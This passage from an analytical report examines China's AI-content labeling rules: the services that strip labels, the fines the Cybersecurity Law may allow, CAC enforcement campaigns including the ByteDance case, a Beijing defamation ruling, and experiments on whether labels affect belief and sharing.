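Some customers have reasons other than fraud. OCPL notes that some want their AI art to look less mechanical, and others may find it too expensive or complicated to get an unmarked version from the generating service. Article 9 might have allowed the service to give this second group one, but a removal seller keeps no log for investigators and may also remove the implicit label.

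Article 10 covers the sellers only if they help someone act maliciously. That is easier to prove for a shop that advertises the removal of AI labels than for a general photo editor that can also remove them. Differences between platforms also help the sellers. Shen Yulin, deputy director of a provincial computing center in Gansu, told Xinhua that a file one platform would label may get past another after a simple change, because their standards and detectors differ.

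## How the rules are enforced and what they have achieved

Neither labeling regulation sets a fine. Article 22 of the 2023 Provisions refers to other laws and administrative regulations for penalties and leaves public-order offenses to the police. Article 13 of the 2025 Measures likewise requires the responsible authorities to handle breaches under existing laws and rules (Cyberspace Administration of China, *Notice on Issuing the Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content*, 2025). The most important of these is the Cybersecurity Law, whose amended version took effect on January 1, 2026.

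### Which fines can apply

The amended law does not mention AI labels. In the translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), three articles on fines come closest to the labeling duties:

| Article | Breach | Ordinary sanction | After refusal to correct, or in more serious cases | Gravest cases |
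|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61 | Neglecting security duties, such as keeping network logs for six months | Correction order, warning, optional fine of 10,000 to 50,000 yuan | 50,000 to 500,000 yuan | 500,000 to 10 million yuan, in two tiers |
| 62 | Failing to fix security defects or "other risks" in a product, or to report them | Correction order and warning | 50,000 to 500,000 yuan | As in Article 61 |
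| 69 | Failing to stop, delete, record or report banned information | Correction order, warning, public criticism, optional fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan | 500,000 to 2 million yuan, possible suspension or closure | 2 million to 10 million yuan, with suspension, closure or loss of license |

Ten million yuan is about $1.5 million. The managers and staff directly responsible can also face fines, of up to 1 million yuan each in the most serious cases.

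None of the three articles clearly covers a missing label. Article 24 of the law requires network products and services to meet mandatory national standards, including the labeling standard, so a service that omits the metadata label seems to breach the law itself. But Article 62 sets penalties for only three kinds of conduct under Article 24: installing malicious programs, leaving risks unremedied or unreported, and ending security maintenance early. To fine the service, a regulator would have to treat the missing label as an unremedied risk, which is a possible but somewhat strained reading.

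Article 69 covers information that laws or administrative regulations forbid. The labeling rules rank below both laws and administrative regulations, so a picture of a vase is not banned information just because it is unlabeled. Content about an invented disaster may be banned, because the law prohibits false information that disrupts social order, but a label would not make it legal. Article 61 might apply to a service that gave a customer an unmarked file and kept no logs.

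When a missing label does no further harm, the clearest sanctions are the non-monetary ones in Article 21 of the 2023 interim measures on generative AI. Where no law sets a penalty, the article allows regulators to warn a provider, criticize it publicly and order it to correct the problem. If the provider refuses, they can suspend the service.

This also explains why published figures for the maximum fine conflict. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, gives a ceiling of 2 million yuan for ordinary network operators that neglect security duties and 10 million for operators that fail to control illegal content. An ordinary company is unlikely to reach the top tier of Article 61, because the statute's example for that tier is critical infrastructure losing its main functions. Article 69 has no such example. Both figures are reasonable summaries, but neither is the fine for a missing label.

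The law again leaves penalties for users mostly to other laws. Article 71 refers cases of publishing banned information to them, and Article 75 provides for civil liability, public-order penalties and criminal prosecution.

### The first cases

The earliest well-known case was against a user rather than a company. In May 2023, police in Gansu province announced that they had detained a man surnamed Hong, who they said had used ChatGPT to write versions of a false story that a train crash had killed nine people. More than 20 accounts had posted the story on Baijiahao. The police called this the province's first case since the 2023 Provisions took effect, and they suspected Hong of "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", a broad criminal offense.

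The police objected to the invented crash, not the missing label. Article 6 of the Provisions bans fake news whether or not it is labeled. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, so there was also no Chinese AI service to blame for leaving the text unlabeled.

Labeling became an explicit enforcement target two years later, in a campaign from April to June 2025. According to MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative* (2025), the CAC reported removing more than 960,000 items, closing nearly 3,700 accounts and dealing with over 3,500 AI products. The campaign also targeted face swapping and voice cloning, and the totals do not separate these from poor labeling.

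The first enforcement action that closely matched the 2025 Measures came on November 25, 2025, less than three months after they took effect. *China TMT*, a newsletter from the law firm Bird & Bird, lists the breaches the CAC found in a group of apps but does not name the apps. Some services that generate content had left visible labels off their output or exported files, while others had left out the metadata entries or put them in the wrong place. Some platforms for sharing content had not checked metadata, shown notices or given users a way to declare AI content. The CAC summoned the operators, set deadlines for corrections and had apps removed from stores.

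In February 2026 the CAC shifted enforcement to the people posting content. TechNode (2026) reports that it penalized 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items. In *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin*, Li (2026) calls this the first major enforcement action disclosed since the labeling mandate. The November action against apps came earlier, but the February action was the first with a large published count.

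The February count is narrower than most later ones because the CAC presented it as a campaign against unlabeled AI content, but the violations still included fabricated stories, invented incidents and impersonations of public figures. Many of these posts would have been illegal even with a label. The CAC did not disclose how many accounts had only forgotten to label something harmless.

### The action against ByteDance

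The most prominent company case followed on April 28, 2026, and involved three ByteDance products: the video editor Jianying, the app Maoxiang and the image and video generator Jimeng AI. Chen and Cash of Reuters reported that the CAC found all three had failed to put the labeling requirements into effect properly. TechNode lists the legal basis as the Cybersecurity Law, the interim measures on generative AI and the 2025 Measures. (It calls Jianying and Jimeng by the names of their international versions, CapCut and Dreamina.)

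The CAC had local regulators summon the company's representatives, order corrections, issue warnings and hold the responsible staff accountable. Neither report mentions a fine or removal from app stores, so the sanctions appear milder than those some of the unnamed apps received in November.

The CAC disclosed too little for other companies to learn much from the case. It did not say whether the visible labels, the metadata or both were missing, how much content was affected, which article of the Cybersecurity Law it had applied or what had happened to the staff. No report links the breach to Dreamina's practice of selling subscribers files without visible marks, though that is an obvious possible cause.

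### What the later counts include

From March 2026, the largest figures came from the program that requires choosing a label for short videos. Its labels cover staged scenes and marketing as well as AI, so its totals do not measure AI content alone.

In March, MLex (2026) summarized a CAC statement that six platforms had removed over 37,000 videos, suspended more than 3,400 accounts and added labels to over 600,000 videos in one month. By May 12, the CAC's total since January had reached 520,000 short videos and 68,000 accounts, according to Yicai Global (2026). These periods overlap with each other and with the February campaign, so adding the figures would probably count some posts twice.

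The examples that the CAC published in May include both AI-generated videos and scenes performed by actors. China Daily describes unlabeled AI videos of primates protecting their young from crocodiles and of dogs cooking. Other accounts had staged scenes of delivery drivers facing discrimination without marking them as fiction.

On July 10 the CAC published results for nearly two months under the compulsory system. Platforms had removed more than 241,000 videos, penalized over 21,000 accounts and corrected or added labels 1.275 million times, about five times the number of videos removed. The examples in the notice are all invented or acted stories, such as a single father delivering meals with his child and a driver rescuing newlyweds stranded on a highway. The CAC did not attribute any of them to AI. It also had local offices summon some small and medium-sized platforms that had not enforced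 the system, but it did not name them.

Central News Agency's *China's Cyberspace Administration Punishes 98,000 Self-Media Accounts for Uncited Sources* (2026) reports a still larger figure from the spring, but that crackdown had even less to do with AI. The accounts' "labeling" violations were failures to cite sources properly, including in posts about the conflict between the United States and Iran.

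The September figures come from a campaign against AI misuse in general. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports more than 5.61 million items removed, 49,000 accounts penalized, and 2,400 websites and apps dealt with. The CAC's September notice groups its examples under seven headings, including vulgar remakes of classic novels, fake disaster scenes, impersonation, disturbing cartoons that harm children, and software that runs fake accounts. None of the seven is about missing labels. The notice mentions labels only when describing how chatbots such as Doubao and Qianwen had tightened their compliance.

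The total is nearly six times that of the 2025 campaign, but the campaigns had different targets and lengths, and the volume of AI content rose between them, so the increase does not show that misuse grew or enforcement improved by the same factor. To measure whether false AI content became rarer, the CAC would need to check a random sample of posts at regular intervals, and it has published no results from such checks.

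### A court case with a missing label

Courts can also take a missing label into account in civil suits. In March 2026, a Beijing court ruled against a user who had made AI videos about a deceased livestreaming host. The videos falsely claimed that the host had depended on pills and alcohol and had been pressured to stream 15 hours a day. The host's agency sued over the damage to its reputation. According to China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026), the court ordered an apology and compensation, and noted that the user had neither labeled the videos as AI-generated nor cited sources.

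Although the missing label helped the agency's case, the ruling did not depend on it. A label would have removed one of the user's breaches, but the content would still have been defamatory. The court stressed that users must check whether AI-generated content is true before publishing it, and the presiding judge, Wu Jiao, said that using AI was no excuse for spreading falsehoods.

### How widely services apply labels

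Yu Yonghe of the CAC, the regulator, wrote in a February 2026 article translated by Geopolitechs that Doubao, DeepSeek, Qianwen, Wenxin and other major services had labeled more than 150 billion items in the first four months under the 2025 Measures. They had also given users more than 1 billion files containing labels.

Yu, who runs the bureau responsible for the system, described the figures as preliminary and did not explain how the companies counted items. China had 602 million users of generative AI at the end of 2025, so 150 billion items is about two per user per day. That is plausible if each chatbot reply counts as one item, but then most of the total may be text that nobody posted.

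Sharing platforms added 220 million notices, about one for every 680 items in this total, but that ratio does not measure how many labeled items the platforms caught, because most chatbot replies stay in the chat and some of the posts with notices came from tools outside the count. The share of AI-generated posts that had a notice would be more useful, but Yu did not give it. His numbers show that the largest companies built labeling into their products quickly, which a rule without clear fines might not have achieved.

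### Whether people notice and use the labels

One month after the Measures took effect, the secretariat of the national cybersecurity standards committee surveyed internet users. Yu reports that 76.4% had clearly noticed more labels on social media, news sites and video platforms. Sixty percent thought the labels alerted them effectively and helped them identify AI content.

The committee wrote the practical guidance for the system, so it had an interest in a good result. Yu gives no sample size, question wording or method of finding respondents. People can reasonably report whether they have seen more labels, so the first result is still believable. The second is weaker evidence, since someone may find a label helpful and still believe a false story. Testing whether labels help would require showing people real and generated posts and counting their mistakes.

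Xinhua, the state news agency, published two stronger claims by a research team at Xi'an Jiaotong University in a largely favorable article. The first was that users' skepticism toward unfamiliar content had risen by nearly 40% since the rules took effect. The article does not explain how the team measured skepticism, whom it asked or whether it had a comparison group. AI video also became more realistic and more common over the same months, which could have made people warier even without labels.

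More skepticism is not necessarily an improvement either, since people who learn to doubt fake flood videos may also doubt a genuine flood warning. The team's other claim, that tracing is faster, rests on the one cross-border investigation that took 12 hours. That case could have been fast for reasons other than metadata, and the article does not identify the agency that handled it.

### Experiments on belief and sharing

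An experiment from before the Measures gives reasons to doubt that labels change what people believe. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content Labels On Perceived Accuracy* describes how Li and Yang tested labels on health misinformation in April 2024. They recruited 957 people in China through an online panel and excluded 157 who finished too fast to have read the material. Half of the remaining 800 saw a yellow warning sign with the words "Content generated by AI" at the lower left of each item, and the other half saw no labels.

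Each participant read four short texts: an accurate and an inaccurate news item, and an accurate and an inaccurate advertisement. ChatGPT wrote the inaccurate texts, and experts checked them. Participants rated each text's accuracy and credibility, and their own willingness to share it, from 1 to 7.

Overall, the labels had no significant effect on any of the three ratings. Participants gave the false news item an average accuracy score of 4.64 whether or not it had a label. They clearly rated true items above false ones, so they were paying some attention to the content.

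The labels' only significant effect was a very small one on willingness to share, and it was less favorable to true content than to false. With a label, willingness to share fell from 5.39 to 5.23 for true news and from 4.74 to 4.54 for true advertisements. It barely changed for false advertisements and rose from 4.25 to 4.48 for false news. None of these individual changes was significant, so the experiment does not establish that labels spread misinformation, but it gives no sign that they stop it either.

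The study's design limits how far this applies to the Chinese system. The accurate texts were real material from a state broadcaster's health site and a food brand, so the labels on them were presumably false. Li and Yang also recruited the labeled group before the unlabeled one, which is a weaker method than randomly assigning people from one pool. More than 90% of participants had at least an undergraduate education.

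The experiment's biggest limitation is that it used text. An article written by AI can be perfectly accurate, so the label gives readers little help in deciding whether to believe it. But a viewer who learns that AI made a realistic video of a collapsing bridge also learns that the video isn't footage of a real collapse. In a harmless example from Xinhua's article, Wang Hao, who runs a guesthouse in Lanzhou, posted an unlabeled AI video of his "new Maybach" in August 2025, and old friends began calling to ask for loans. Wang thought nobody would have believed the video a month later, under the new rules. He may be right, though he would have had to label it himself or rely on the platform to catch it.

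Experiments abroad have found larger effects, but not more accurate judgments. In *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated, Even If True or Human-Made* (2024), Altay and Gilardi tested nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. An AI label made participants less likely to believe or share a headline whether it was true or false, which supports the worry that labels also make people doubt accurate content.

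Li and Yang cite research on an "implied truth" effect, in which people find misinformation more credible when it lacks a warning that other items have. If AI labels have the same effect, a video that slips past a platform's checks could become more convincing as labels become more common. These studies have not tested whether this happens on Chinese platforms, where it would matter more than almost anywhere else because users see so many labels.

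### The dispute over the benefits

Yu argued that marking, checking and tracing work together and had effectively reduced the opportunities to spread false information. He also credited labels with helping to settle intellectual property questions, identify forged evidence in court, and stop shoppers from using fake pictures to claim refunds. These uses are sensible, especially the last, because a seller can check a file's metadata before paying a refund. But Yu gave no figures for any of them, or for the amount of false information before and after September 2025.

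His argument is most convincing for people who don't intend to deceive. Someone who shares an amusing AI video will usually leave the metadata alone, and the notice may stop a stranger from mistaking the video for real footage. The argument is weaker for fraudsters, who can pay a few yuan to have the label removed.

Critics quoted by Xinhua want clearer penalties and more consistent labels. Jiang Yanshuang, a researcher at Beijing Normal University, called the regulatory technology on most platforms fragile and asked for specifications suited to each platform and type of content. The complaint about penalties seems justified. A company can read both labeling regulations, the Cybersecurity Law and the reports on ByteDance without learning what penalty it would face for a missing label. Vague penalties give the CAC flexibility, and removal from an app store may deter a company more than a fine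 of 50,000 yuan. But vague penalties also make it hard to tell whether regulators treat large and small companies alike.

The rules may also burden honest users most. They declare their AI content and accept any effect the label has on their audience, and some have to defend their own drawings against false flags. Users who intend to deceive can skip the declaration and may never be caught. The enforcement record partly counters this concern, because most of the accounts the CAC chose to publicize had invented stories or impersonated people, and platforms corrected the labels on far more short videos than they removed. But neither the CAC nor the platforms have published how many flags were wrong or how many users got them reversed.

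Yu promised more inspections, strict treatment of platforms that repeatedly refuse to correct problems, and action against suppliers of tools that undermine labels. He did not announce a scale of fines.
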